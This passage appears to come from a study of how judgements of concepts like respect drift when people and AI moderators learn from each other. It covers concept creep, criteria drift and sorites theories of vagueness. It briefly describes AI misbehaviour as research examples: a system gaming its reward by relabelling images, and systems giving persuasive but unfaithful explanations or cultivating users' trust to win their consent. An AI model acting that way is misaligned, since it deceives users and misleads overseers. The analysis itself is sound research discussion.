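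cut-off = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)).

A moderator who goes from 80% hits and 20% false alarms to 90% and 34% has the same ability as before, about 1.7. Only the cut-off has changed, from 0 to −0.43, so the moderator marks messages more readily. The calculation needs an agreed verdict on each message, but none exists for respect, so the forum would have to use last year's verdicts as the standard.

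Automated graders can differ in their cut-offs too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, found two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed from each other by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. *Who Drifted* (2026) deliberately produced a similar shift by telling a grading model to be strict and to choose the lower score when either of two seemed to fit. A forum that updates its grading model could therefore record a rise in disrespect even if its members haven't changed.

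Comparisons can't reveal a moved cut-off, since they only rank cases. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects more broadly to learning values from choices. A person may prefer one answer to another out of deep conviction, whim, conformity, misunderstanding or a wish to steer the system, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. He concludes that no amount of further behavioural data can show which reason was behind it. That seems right for more of the same ratings, but asking different questions, as in the table, can rule out some explanations.

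### When the worst cases become rare

People can change what they count as an example of a concept just because of the cases they have seen recently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6% for one group of students and stayed at half for the other. By the end, the first group called some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The second group's answers hardly changed.

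More complex judgements shifted in the same way. When threatening faces became rare, 48 students began to see neutral faces as threatening. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant presented as a remedy for itching.

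The shift appeared even in students who knew that blue dots would become rarer, and in students whom the researchers had told to judge a colour the same way each time. When the researchers offered $10 to the five most consistent people, the estimated shift was about 30% smaller than in students who received neither the instruction nor the offer. A larger prize might have reduced it further. The shift was much the same when the share of blue dots fell suddenly from half to 6% as when it fell gradually, so it doesn't depend on each step being too small to notice.

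Two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reproduced the result with colours. The mix of colours also affected how similar people thought two colours were, so the change may not be limited to the cut-off. Dolan (2022) reports a study by Devine and colleagues in which seeing more thin bodies changed what women considered a normal weight. However, Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to later work in which young men's judgements shifted with the number of muscular bodies they saw but not with the number of thin ones. They suspect that social expectations influence where the effect appears.

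One explanation is range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge a case by comparing it with others they have seen. Applied to the forum,

judged severity = w × (position between the mildest and worst messages seen) + (1 − w) × (share of messages seen that are milder),

where w is the weight that people give to the range. When severe messages become rare, a borderline message ranks higher among those that remain, so it seems worse. Albrecht and Spektor cite a follow-up by Levari in which more extreme examples of the rare category kept the relative position of borderline cases the same. This reduced the shift or removed it.

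Another factor is whether people find out when they are wrong. In visual searches, such as checking baggage scans for weapons, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) investigated why the dot experiments had produced the opposite result. According to Albrecht and Spektor, concepts expand mainly when nobody tells people the right answers, and feedback can reverse the effect. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake-ID checks, suggests that people without feedback treat their own lopsided answers as a sign that their standard is off. Someone who has said "not blue" to nearly everything may conclude that their definition of blue is too strict.

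Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when fractures were common. This difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. Neither group's ability to distinguish images with fractures from those without depended on how common fractures were.

### What moderation does to the members' line

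Nobody can tell forum members the correct answer about whether a message is disrespectful, so they are in much the same position as the students with the dots. If the assistant removes the worst messages, members may start counting milder ones as disrespectful.

Suppose members see equal numbers of messages at every severity from 0 to 100, and call a message disrespectful if it is more than 60% of the way up the range they see. Their threshold starts at 60. The assistant learns this threshold and hides everything above it. The worst visible message now scores 60, so the members' threshold falls to 36. After retraining, the assistant hides everything above 36, and the threshold falls to about 22. If members judged only by what was visible, almost every message would eventually count as disrespectful.

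People probably remember their old standard to some extent. If they give it half the weight,

members' next line = ½ × 60 + ½ × (0.6 × assistant's line).

Their line then falls to 48 and 44 before settling at about 43, 17 points below the original. A low gain, 0.3 in this case, makes a loop stable and quick to settle, but it doesn't keep people's standards where they were.

Members may not realise that the forum has improved. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a problem can overlook their own success, because they judge each new case against the better conditions they have created. Moderators who review only hidden messages could have the opposite experience. They see mostly severe messages, so their threshold should rise while the members' threshold falls. The two groups could then accuse each other of having lost all sense of proportion, even if both are acting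 in good faith.

The assistant may also shift in the opposite direction from the members. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a series of cases in which one category fell from half of the total to about a tenth. On a similarly lopsided test, the network recognised nearly all cases of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. Systems trained to minimise errors tend to favour the more common answer in uncertain cases. So when disrespectful messages become rare, an assistant might let more borderline messages through just as members become less willing to accept them. The network was very simple, and Albrecht and Spektor acknowledge that more complex ones may behave differently.

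Exposure can also make people more tolerant. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students called fewer borderline dots blue. If the assistant replaces stricter human moderators and rude messages become more common, members may likewise call fewer borderline messages rude.

Habituation, in which repetition dulls a person's reaction, could also make members more tolerant. It should weaken their reactions even to severe messages, whereas the students' answers about dots changed mainly in the middle of the range. A member might still call a message at 90 disrespectful but no longer be upset by it. Asking members both whether a message is disrespectful and how much it bothers them would help to distinguish habituation from a change in their concept of disrespect. In either case, retraining can reinforce the change, because tolerant members teach the assistant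 to leave up more of the messages that made them tolerant.

A line that moves with circumstances can be reasonable. In Big Think, Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, gives the example of an emergency room full of gunshot victims, where a patient with a broken arm has to wait. But a radiologist shouldn't start seeing tumours in healthy tissue because real tumours have become rare. Moderators with one hour a day can sensibly deal with that day's worst messages. If the forum suspends anyone who is disrespectful three times, though, it needs a fixed line for what counts as disrespectful.

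### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" for the expansion of psychology's concepts of harm. Levari and colleagues list abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction, mental disorder and prejudice among the concepts that have expanded. They also mention aggression, which a 1960 dictionary defined as an unprovoked attack or invasion but which can now include making too little eye contact.

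A concept can expand to include milder cases of a familiar kind or new kinds of cases. The experiments with dots and faces are relevant mainly to milder cases. They might explain why members begin to object to gentle teasing, but they do little to explain why members begin to object to quoting old posts.

Levari and colleagues note that some people see this expansion as political correctness and others as social awakening, and they don't take sides. Those who consider it an error can argue that a word stops being useful when it covers too much. If "abuse" includes both a beating and a sharp remark, calling something abuse conveys little about how serious it is, and people may punish the remark as if it were the beating. The experiments also show that concepts can expand without anyone discovering a reason to expand them.

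Those who see the change as moral learning can reply that people often have a reason for it. If research shows that excluding a child does as much harm as hitting them, it makes sense to call both bullying. People may have meant "serious, repeated harm to a weaker child" all along and been wrong about what causes it. In that case, their beliefs have changed but not the meaning of the word.

The experiments don't settle the dispute, because each person made at most 1,000 judgements in a single study and the historical changes took decades. They do show that a concept's expansion is, by itself, poor evidence of moral insight. People's judgements after severe cases become common again are better evidence. If people stop counting the milder cases, scarcity probably caused the expansion. If they keep the wider concept and can name a harm they had overlooked, they have probably learned something.

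### Criteria that form during grading

Unlike the members so far, who had a line before anyone asked about it, people often work out what they think while judging. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants used EvalGen, a tool for checking a model's outputs. It suggests criteria, such as length or tone, which the user can edit. It then writes several possible checks for each criterion while the user gives sample outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and selects the checks that best match those grades.

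The nine participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading helped them define the criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Letting people grade some outputs before choosing criteria didn't prevent it. They kept refining the criteria as they saw more outputs, and even went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. Nine people are too few to show how common the problem is, but developers of later tools take it seriously. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which looks for criteria by examining what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest.

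Criteria drift can happen without a change of meaning. A moderator who has never seen a sarcastic compliment may have no view about it, so her first verdict fills a gap in her criteria. If she later reverses that verdict and corrects her earlier grades, she considers them mistakes, and the training data needs to reflect the correction. If she has accepted 100 sarcastic compliments and then rejected 100 similar ones, a model that learns from all 200 grades will treat her as evenly split, even though she never was. In a feedback loop, the current system also produces or selects the cases that people grade, so it influences which criteria they form.

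When people revise their criteria, an automated grader may not follow the new ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations about health by reversing the meaning of each criterion and leaving the graded answer unchanged. A grader that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict, but it did so only 16.8% of the time for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. A model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. If the forum rewrote its definition of respect, a grader like this might keep applying much of the old one.

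### Systems that suggest what people mean

A system can help people work out their criteria by suggesting some. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) tested this with the concept of respect. In a simple game, four agents each owned an orchard, and 21 participants judged whether one agent behaved respectfully towards the others. The system showed them a few varied examples and asked them to explain their verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo guessed what the verdicts were based on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested other things to consider, such as whether the agent picked up rubbish. Participants could correct the guess, adopt a suggestion and explain the examples again. The system then asked about an example that was hard for it to classify.

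The participants understood respect in very different ways. Between them they used 12 features of the agent's behaviour, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. A model trained on everyone's verdicts together did no better than chance. The system with guesses and suggestions predicted individual participants' verdicts with 68% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A version that used only their initial explanations reached 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%.

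In interviews, many participants said their definition of respect had changed during the session, and several credited the system's suggestions. Participants judged the test examples after the conversation, so the nine-point improvement in the first study is hard to interpret. The system may have learned people's existing definitions more accurately, or it may have changed those definitions and then scored well on the new ones. Blair and colleagues could separate these explanations by asking people to judge the test examples both before and after the conversation.

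The system can influence this kind of learning, because the result depends partly on what it suggests. That may be acceptable if the suggestions help people notice things they already care about, but it would be worrying if the system learned to suggest whichever definition was easiest to satisfy.

### Cases the concept was never made for

A system and a person can use the same word for different concepts without noticing, as long as they only encounter cases that fit both concepts or neither. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention an image classifier that learned to associate "wolf" with the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. They argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values, and that this requires continuing interaction.

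Stuart Armstrong calls it model splintering when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to a new situation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a range of cases. At one extreme, a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. At the other, a new scientific theory can replace the whole framework in which people defined a concept. Sometimes an old concept has more than one successor. "Temperature" now refers to a quantity in physics, but how hot or cold something feels also descends directly from the original idea.

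Armstrong illustrates the danger with a system that earns a reward for pictures labelled "happy". In its training data, every picture of a smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every picture of an unsmiling face has "sad". If the system then learns to change the text, it could earn its reward by writing "happy" on a picture of someone miserable, because its training data didn't establish whether the face or the word mattered. Armstrong proposes that the system should notice that the face and the word no longer match and generate several candidates for what the reward was supposed to mean.

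A picture contains countless features, most of them irrelevant. In another of his examples, the training images show two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. The label could depend on the top digit, the bottom digit or any curve within either. If the system later sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the two digits sometimes differ, so it should consider both the top digit and the bottom digit as possible bases for the label. Unlabelled cases can therefore reveal which distinctions the system needs to ask about, but not which answer people want.

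The forum faces a similar choice if it introduces chatbots that take part in discussions. When members insult each other, they both hurt someone and make the discussion nastier. An insult to a chatbot may hurt nobody but still make the discussion nastier. Members who had always agreed about insults might then disagree, because they had never needed to decide whether the hurt or the nastiness made an insult disrespectful.

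Armstrong considers the step from "all men are created equal" to votes for women a successful extrapolation, even though it contradicted what the original writers intended. He doesn't think any theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and he thinks its difficulty is mainly a question for experiments.

### Does "transparency" change its meaning?

Spizzirri argues that AI systems themselves create cases that their values don't fit. He calls this the extended frame problem, after an older puzzle about how a system can tell what is relevant to its task. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decisions. According to Spizzirri, "transparency" has now split into two concepts, clear explanation and faithful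 explanation.

Spizzirri makes the same argument about "consent". A system may learn to get users' explicit approval before it acts. If it also builds an emotional bond with them, because trusting users are easier to assist, they may approve of things they would otherwise have refused. Their explicit approval then no longer shows that they chose freely. Spizzirri thinks retraining could correct for an ordinary change in the cases a system receives, but not for this change, because people would express their new preferences in the old vocabulary.

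One way to test whether a word's meaning has changed is to describe the new case in full to people who learned the word before AI was widespread. If they heard that a system's convincing explanation was unrelated to its real reasons, most would probably say the system wasn't transparent, as they would of an official who gave a tidy but false reason for refusing a permit. People have also long distrusted consent that a swindler obtains by befriending a lonely person. Both examples look like new cases of old distinctions. The developers' definitions left those distinctions out, and nothing in the training data exposed the omission.

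This also weakens the argument against retraining. People could compare a faithful explanation with an equally clear but false one, and their choices would teach the system to prefer the faithful one. But people usually can't tell which explanation is faithful because they lack evidence about the case, which a new vocabulary wouldn't supply. Spizzirri has a stronger argument that developers shouldn't freeze a specification, since even a new case of an old distinction can show that the specification was incomplete.

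The case of the forum's chatbots is more likely to involve a change of meaning. Members might know all the facts and still disagree about whether someone can be disrespectful to a chatbot, because their earlier use of "disrespectful" doesn't settle the question. If they decide insulting a chatbot isn't disrespectful because nobody gets hurt, they have settled how the concept applies to a new case. They might then apply the same reasoning to insults about people who will never read them. If they begin to excuse old messages they used to condemn, the word no longer covers the same cases.

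## The sorites argument applied to values

When a word comes to cover different cases in small steps, there may be no single step that anyone can object to. The forum's members agree that a message at 90 is disrespectful and that one at 10 isn't, but none of them could show that disrespect begins at exactly 60. "Disrespectful" is vague, meaning it has clear cases on both sides and no clear boundary between them. The sorites argument, which is more than two thousand years old, starts from this lack of a boundary. Applied to values, it seems to prove that the line an assistant draws may end up anywhere, as long as it moves slowly enough.

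### From heaps to messages

Historians usually credit the argument to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name "sorites" comes from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates it with grains of wheat. One grain doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Enough steps of this kind lead to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap, which is plainly false even though every premise looks true.

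The argument needs a sorites series, which is a row of cases running from a clear instance of a concept to a clear non-instance, with each case nearly the same as the last. It also assumes that a very small difference between two cases never decides whether a vague word applies. Philosophers call this principle tolerance, following Wright's *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975). In an example from the philosopher Sweeney, 100,000 men stand in a row, the first with no hair and each of the others with one hair more than the man before him. The first man is bald, so by tolerance the second is too, and so on down the row to the last man, who has 99,999 hairs.

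For respect, the series can run across messages:

1. A message of severity 90 is disrespectful.
2. For every n, if a message of severity n is disrespectful, so is one of severity n − 1.
3. Therefore, a message of severity 0 is disrespectful.

The sorites argument can also apply across versions of the assistant. Suppose the first version's line is at 60, and each retraining raises it by 0.04 points. If the forum gets 10,000 messages spread evenly over the scale, consecutive versions treat only four of them differently.

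1. The first version's interpretation of respect is acceptable.
2. An interpretation that differs imperceptibly from an acceptable one is acceptable.
3. Therefore, the thousandth version's interpretation is acceptable.

The thousandth version has its line at 99.96, so it hides four messages out of 10,000.

Both arguments are valid in form, meaning that their conclusions must be true if their premises are. In the first, we apply the second premise to 90 and conclude that a message at 89 is disrespectful, then apply it to 89, and so on for 90 steps. The second argument takes 999 such steps. Anyone who rejects the conclusions must therefore reject a premise or the logic.

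Tolerance is the obvious premise to reject, but rejecting it is awkward. If a message at 90 is disrespectful and one at 0 isn't, then somewhere in the row a disrespectful message seems to be right next to an acceptable one that is only one point milder. That would be a sharp boundary, which vague words don't seem to have.

The argument also works in reverse. A message at 0 isn't disrespectful, and if a message at n isn't disrespectful, neither is one at n + 1, so a message at 90 isn't disrespectful either. Tolerance therefore supports hiding every message just as well as hiding none, and anyone who uses it to defend a drift towards leniency also defends a drift towards strictness.

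### Why tolerance seems true

People learn a word like "disrespectful" from examples and apply it by reading a message, without measuring anything. They could hardly do this if a difference too small to notice could change whether the word applied. If the forum suspends people for disrespect, it also seems unfair for a suspension to depend on a difference nobody can detect.

In *Language-Mastery and the Sorites Paradox* (1976), Wright describes a common picture of how people master a language, in which they absorb information that a theory could in principle state precisely, even for vague words. Sutton (2018) sums up the dilemma Wright derives from the paradox. If we can discover the rules we follow by reflecting on our own use of words, and tolerance is one of those rules, then the rules contradict each other. Otherwise, we must give up reflection as a way of discovering them.

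Giving up reflection seems the better choice for the forum. Moderators may sincerely believe that one point never matters, but if they judged every message in the row, they would still hide the one at 90 and leave up the one at 0, so they couldn't be following tolerance at every step. Their verdicts are better evidence of how they use the word than their stated principle is. An engineer who added tolerance to the assistant's written principles, along with one clear example at each end, would give it contradictory instructions.

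### A hidden line

Epistemicists, the best known today being Timothy Williamson, reject tolerance. They believe that every vague word has a sharp boundary and that its vagueness is our ignorance of where the boundary lies. On this view, one of the 90 steps, perhaps the one from 61 to 60, leads from a disrespectful message to an acceptable one. Wright's *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1995) explains that, for epistemicists, it is a complete mistake to picture a concept as a shadow with blurred edges, as people usually do. According to Williamson, speakers' tendencies to use a word in certain ways fix its boundary, but nobody can know all those tendencies or how they combine.

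Williamson can also explain why tolerance is so tempting. We judge severity inexactly, so we can know that a message is disrespectful only if slightly milder ones are disrespectful too. This gives a principle that resembles tolerance:

if we know that a message of severity n is disrespectful, then a message of severity n − 1 is disrespectful.

This principle doesn't produce a chain. If we know that a message at 75 is disrespectful, it follows that one at 74 is too. To take the next step, we would have to know that the message at 74 is disrespectful, and the principle doesn't guarantee that.

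A learner that accepted epistemicism would assign probabilities to the line's possible positions and update them, as the assistant did when it weighed 60 against 70. It should also expect some uncertainty to remain no matter how many verdicts it collects.

Many philosophers can't see how usage could fix a boundary that no speaker has drawn. If members are as inclined to call a message disrespectful as to deny that it is, nothing seems to settle whether the word applies. Williamson replies that truth and falsity aren't symmetrical. A statement is false if nothing makes it true, so a tie means that the word doesn't apply. He also points out that nobody, whatever their theory, can calculate a word's meaning from its use. These replies defend the view against a charge of incoherence, but they give little reason to believe that the boundary exists.

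Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, reports an argument by Russ Shafer-Landau that epistemicism would leave us with implausibly many moral truths that nobody could ever know. If usage fixes the line, a change in usage can also move it, so an assistant that has for years influenced how members talk may have helped to move the line it is trying to find.

### Many permissible lines

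Supervaluationists such as Kit Fine think usage leaves the boundary partly undecided, ruling out some ways of making a word precise and permitting the rest. Suppose usage permits drawing the line for "disrespectful" at any whole number from 55 to 65. A statement is then true if it holds on all eleven lines, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. So it is true that a message at 90 is disrespectful, but neither true nor false that a message at 62 is.

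Tolerance comes out false because every permissible line falls between two neighboring messages. Yet no single step in the argument is false, since 79 of the 90 steps hold on every permissible line and each of the other 11 fails on only one, a different line for each step. So it is true that the row contains a last disrespectful message, but it isn't true of any particular message that it is the last.

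This sounds to critics like a sharp boundary after all, or like a "there is" statement with nothing to make it true. Supervaluationists answer that a sharp boundary would require it to be true of some particular message that it is the last. Similarly, someone who has promised a friend one of ten identical chairs owes the friend a chair, but no particular chair. Rosanna Keefe, another defender, admits that the results are counterintuitive but accepts them because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

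A harder problem is that 55 and 65 are sharp limits too. Usage does not settle whether 54 is a permissible line, just as it does not settle whether 60 is the correct one. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for every theory that divides cases into clear and unclear ones.

This problem is less serious for a learner than for a theory. The assistant could keep the whole set of permissible lines, hide messages above all of them, leave up messages below all of them and refer the rest to moderators. If messages were evenly spread, moderators would have to review about 10% of them. If the operators aren't sure about 54, they can refer everything between 50 and 70, which requires more reviews but doesn't commit them to any claim about the exact limits. Unlike the epistemicist's learner, this one wouldn't expect more verdicts to narrow the range to a single line.

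### Losses that add up

Another group of philosophers thinks that truth comes in degrees. Suppose the statement that a message is disrespectful is completely true at severity 100, completely false at 0, and loses 0.01 of its truth with each point in between. Each of the 100 steps from 100 down to 0 is then very nearly true. Dorothy Edgington's rule for valid arguments is that

shortfall of the conclusion ≤ sum of the shortfalls of the premises,

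where a premise that is 0.99 true has a shortfall of 0.01. Three such steps leave the conclusion at least 0.97 true. A hundred can leave it with nothing. This explains why each step is believable and why short chains are reliable when long ones aren't.

The losses in a sorites series add up because the steps don't fail independently. If there are 100 equally good places to draw the line, each makes a different one of the 100 steps fail, so there is no line on which all the steps hold. Each step loses 0.01, and the total loss is 1. Multiplying would instead give 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, making the absurd conclusion more than a third true. Multiplication is correct only when failures are independent, as with 100 machines that each have a 1% chance of breaking down. Igor Douven and Lieven Decock have suggested that Edgington's degrees have the structure of probabilities, which fits with adding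 the losses.

In the argument about versions, suppose each update can lower the assistant's acceptability by up to 0.001. An operator who approves a version because it is nearly as good as the last, and then treats it as fully acceptable, resets the loss to zero every time. Under Edgington's rule, the operator should add up the losses, which could total 0.5 after 500 updates.

Many systems already produce a graded score for each message. But the assistant must either hide a message or leave it up, so the operators still have to choose a cut-off.

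Critics ask where the numbers come from. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern objects in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2018) that "sweet to degree 0.8" is itself a precise claim, although sweetness is vague. A single scale may also be too simple, since it may be impossible to say whether a cruel joke is more or less disrespectful than a crude insult. Some defenders treat the numbers as a formal device and don't believe in degrees of truth.

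Halpern suggests a more concrete reading, in which the degree is the share of people who would apply the word. The forum could measure this by polling its members. The result would measure agreement among members, so it could rise because the members changed, even if the message didn't. These shares would also break a standard rule of fuzzy logic, by which "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two. If half the members call a message insulting and half call it dishonest, the share who call it both could be anything from none to half.

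### A line that moves along the row

Contextualists think the boundary shifts as a person moves along the series. Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, imagines 50 patches of colour running from red to orange, each just noticeably different from the next. People who judge two neighbours together call them the same colour, but may call them different colours when judging them one at a time. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, give the example of someone exactly 65 years old, whom people may call old when comparing them with someone a day older and middle-aged when comparing them with someone a day younger.

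On Raffman's account, people never give different verdicts on two neighboring cases when they judge them together. Their verdict switches as they move from one pair to the next, and at the same time they become inclined to revise their verdicts on the last few cases. Tolerance is false, but it seems true because we confuse it with a true claim about cases judged side by side.

One objection to contextualism is that it explains how people behave as they go through a series, but the paradox would exist even if nobody judged anything. Contextualists can reply that the cases in a sorites series differ only slightly, and that what counts as slight depends on human judgement. This reply has limited force, because we can state the argument using severity scores, without mentioning what anyone notices.

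Jason Stanley objected that in a sentence such as "if that is a heap, then that is too, and if that is, then that is", the unspoken "a heap" should keep the same meaning throughout, so the boundary can't move. Raffman replied with a sentence like "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", in which the standard for "big" changes even though the word appears only once. The example seems to answer Stanley, since nobody would take the sentence to mean that the flea is as big as an elephant.

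According to Asgeirsson, several philosophers also raise a moral worry. If the boundary depends only on how people use words in a given context, people could settle a moral borderline case just by talking differently, even though settling it should require a reason.

Contextualism matters to a learner because it implies that the way operators ask for a verdict affects the answer. Reviewers who compare consecutive versions of the assistant side by side may judge the two alike at every step. They are more likely to notice a difference if they judge versions separately and in random order.

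### Changing the logic

A few philosophers preserve more of what makes the paradox compelling and instead change the rules of inference. In *Vagueness and Intuitionistic Logic*, Rumfitt examines a later proposal by Wright to use intuitionistic logic for vague words. If tolerance leads to a contradiction, ordinary logic implies that some step in the series fails, while intuitionistic logic implies only that tolerance isn't true. We can therefore reject tolerance without claiming there is a sharp boundary. Wright didn't explain what vague words would have to mean for this logic to be the right one, and Rumfitt offers only a tentative explanation.

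Under a more radical change, which Asgeirsson discusses, each step is valid but a long chain of them is not. A learner built this way would rely on any one comparison between neighbouring cases, but not on a conclusion that depended on a thousand of them. In practice, this resembles carrying losses forward, except that Edgington's rule also shows how large the loss can be over a given number of steps.

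Peter Unger took the opposite course and accepted that nothing is a heap. The equivalent for values is that nothing is disrespectful, generous or brave. The forum's verdicts would be useless to a system that learned this.

### The observer's state

Like Raffman's account, Halpern's own makes a verdict depend on the person as well as the case, but he expresses this in a formal logic. He begins with a robot that tastes coffee using a sensor that measures sugar in units of ten grains. For a cup with n grains, the reading lies between (n − 4) ÷ 10 and (n + 4) ÷ 10, both rounded down. Two equally sweet cups can give readings one unit apart, so the robot reports cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one.

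The robot therefore reports any two cups one grain apart as equally sweet, but always reports cups 28 or more grains apart as different. (Halpern gives 18, which must be a mistake, because cups with 6 and 24 grains can give readings of 1 and 2.) So a row of cups can lead from unsweetened to very sweet coffee without the robot ever reporting a difference between neighbours. The readings are ordinary numbers and aren't paradoxical; only the reports of equal sweetness fail to carry over from one pair to the next.

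Halpern treats heaps similarly. He separates the objective state, such as the number of grains in a pile, from a person's subjective state, which includes their perception of the pile, their personal cut-off and how often they have already answered the question. Tolerance then becomes the claim that a person who calls a pile a heap will still do so after it loses one grain. This is false, because someone who answers after every grain must switch eventually. Halpern suggests it seems true because people imagine answering for the first time. Someone who has just decided that a pile is a heap probably won't change their mind over one grain. The switching point depends on the person's subjective state, so everyone doesn't always switch at the same number of grains.

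The dot experiments fit this account, since students' verdicts depended on which colours they had recently seen. A drawback is that the account partly replaces the question of whether something is a heap with the question of when people call it one. It also leaves a version of the old puzzle. Halpern allows a third answer, "I'm not prepared to say", but acknowledges that we can then ask when a person first gives it.

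His logic does suggest a useful test. Something is "definitely" the case, according to a given person, if it holds in every subjective state they could be in while the objective facts stay the same. The forum could approximate this test by showing moderators the same message on different days and after different sequences of other messages. Messages that always get the same verdict would make good anchors.

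Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, adds time and allows for several observers. He defines an object as changing imperceptibly if every observer who looks at it at two consecutive moments gives the same verdict both times. An observer whose verdict on such an object changes must have looked away at some point in between, which Tzouvaras calls a "watching gap", because otherwise each verdict would match the one before it and the last would match the first. He gives the example of ageing, which we notice in friends after a long separation but not in spouses, because we see them every day.

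Different observers can have different gaps. A member who reads the forum daily might still find the assistant's standard acceptable, while one who returns after a year is shocked. But Tzouvaras assumes that if one observer can't perceive a change, no one can, and he mostly follows a single observer. His model therefore leaves out members who are more sensitive than others.

Under the theorem, tolerance also still holds for anyone who never looks away, so that person would have to go on calling a pile a heap until only one grain was left. Tzouvaras answers that nobody can watch continuously, and he quotes specialists on attention and vision to support this. But it is hard to see why a blink should change someone's verdict when the pile has lost only a grain or two. Halpern expects even an attentive observer to switch, and Raffman and Hyde point to evidence that people do switch while working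 through a series of pairs. Tzouvaras could count the moment between two pairs as a gap, but if every pause counts, the theorem explains very little.

His definition is still useful in practice, because whether people notice a change depends on how often they look. If sand falls at one grain per millisecond and an observer looks once a second, the pile gains 1,000 grains between looks. Similarly, operators who compare each version of the assistant with the one 500 versions earlier would see a difference of 20 points, instead of the 0.04 between consecutive versions.

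### Vagueness and the choice of feedback

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) connect vagueness with how developers collect feedback. They argue that three common approaches to AI safety each rest on a view of vagueness and favour a different kind of feedback.

| View of vagueness | Standard that goes with it | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a right choice, which we may not know yet | Learning people's preferences |
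| Ontic incomparabilism | No single scheme can rank everyone's values | Refusal |
| Semantic indeterminism | Meanings are fuzzy and depend on a community's agreement | Equitable outcomes |

On the forum, preference learning means collecting more verdicts to get closer to the right line. Refusal means members can reject the whole idea of a machine judging respect, as some critics reject facial recognition. Operators concerned with equitable outcomes would check whether the assistant hides more messages from one group than another. Dobbe and colleagues consider each approach incomplete. In their view, preference learning is inadequate when people's behaviour is hard to observe, and fairness measures depend on what people mean by "fair". They leave open whether refusal alone can lead to anything better.

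Dobbe and colleagues use philosophical labels in nonstandard ways. They suggest that more information may help reveal the sharp boundary that epistemicists believe in, whereas Williamson thinks that nobody can ever find it. They also take epistemicism to imply that any two options are comparable. This doesn't follow, because even if "better" has a sharp boundary, two options could be unequal without either being better.

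Ontic vagueness usually means that objects or properties themselves have unclear boundaries. Dobbe and colleagues combine it with the idea that some values have no common measure, which could be true even if every boundary were sharp. Their example of semantic indeterminism is that Persians and Romans might confidently use different cut-offs for "heap". Most philosophers would call this a difference between two languages and reserve "vagueness" for indecision within one. But the broader usage has some precedent, since Halpern also calls a word vague if its use varies between speakers.

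These differences weaken the proposed links between views and methods. A developer can learn preferences without believing in a hidden line, for example by estimating what share of members would object, and an epistemicist can refuse a system because it has too much power. The table is more convincing as a description of tendencies in the research than of what each view logically requires.

Dobbe and colleagues' central claim is that mathematical formalism alone can't resolve vagueness and that people must deliberate. Formalism can produce a precise boundary, such as "hide everything above 60", but it can't show that 60 is a better choice than 61. The theories of vagueness support this point. Epistemicists say no one can know where the line is, supervaluationists treat all permissible lines alike, and Halpern's logic takes each person's cut-off as given.

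But the gap that formalism leaves can be small. If every permissible line lies between 55 and 65, about 90% of evenly spread messages get the same treatment whichever line the forum adopts. When members deliberate and vote for 60, their vote gives that cut-off authority because the people it affects had a say in it and can reopen the question. They haven't discovered a boundary that philosophers missed, and the word stays just as vague in ordinary conversation.

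Much of the case for deliberation in *Hard Choices* comes from a different problem, conflict between values. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options are comparable in importance but so different in kind that none is better and they aren't equal either. A forum that has to choose between courtesy and frank argument may face such a choice even if it can measure both exactly. Removing all the vagueness from "disrespectful" wouldn't settle it.

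### What follows from a missing boundary

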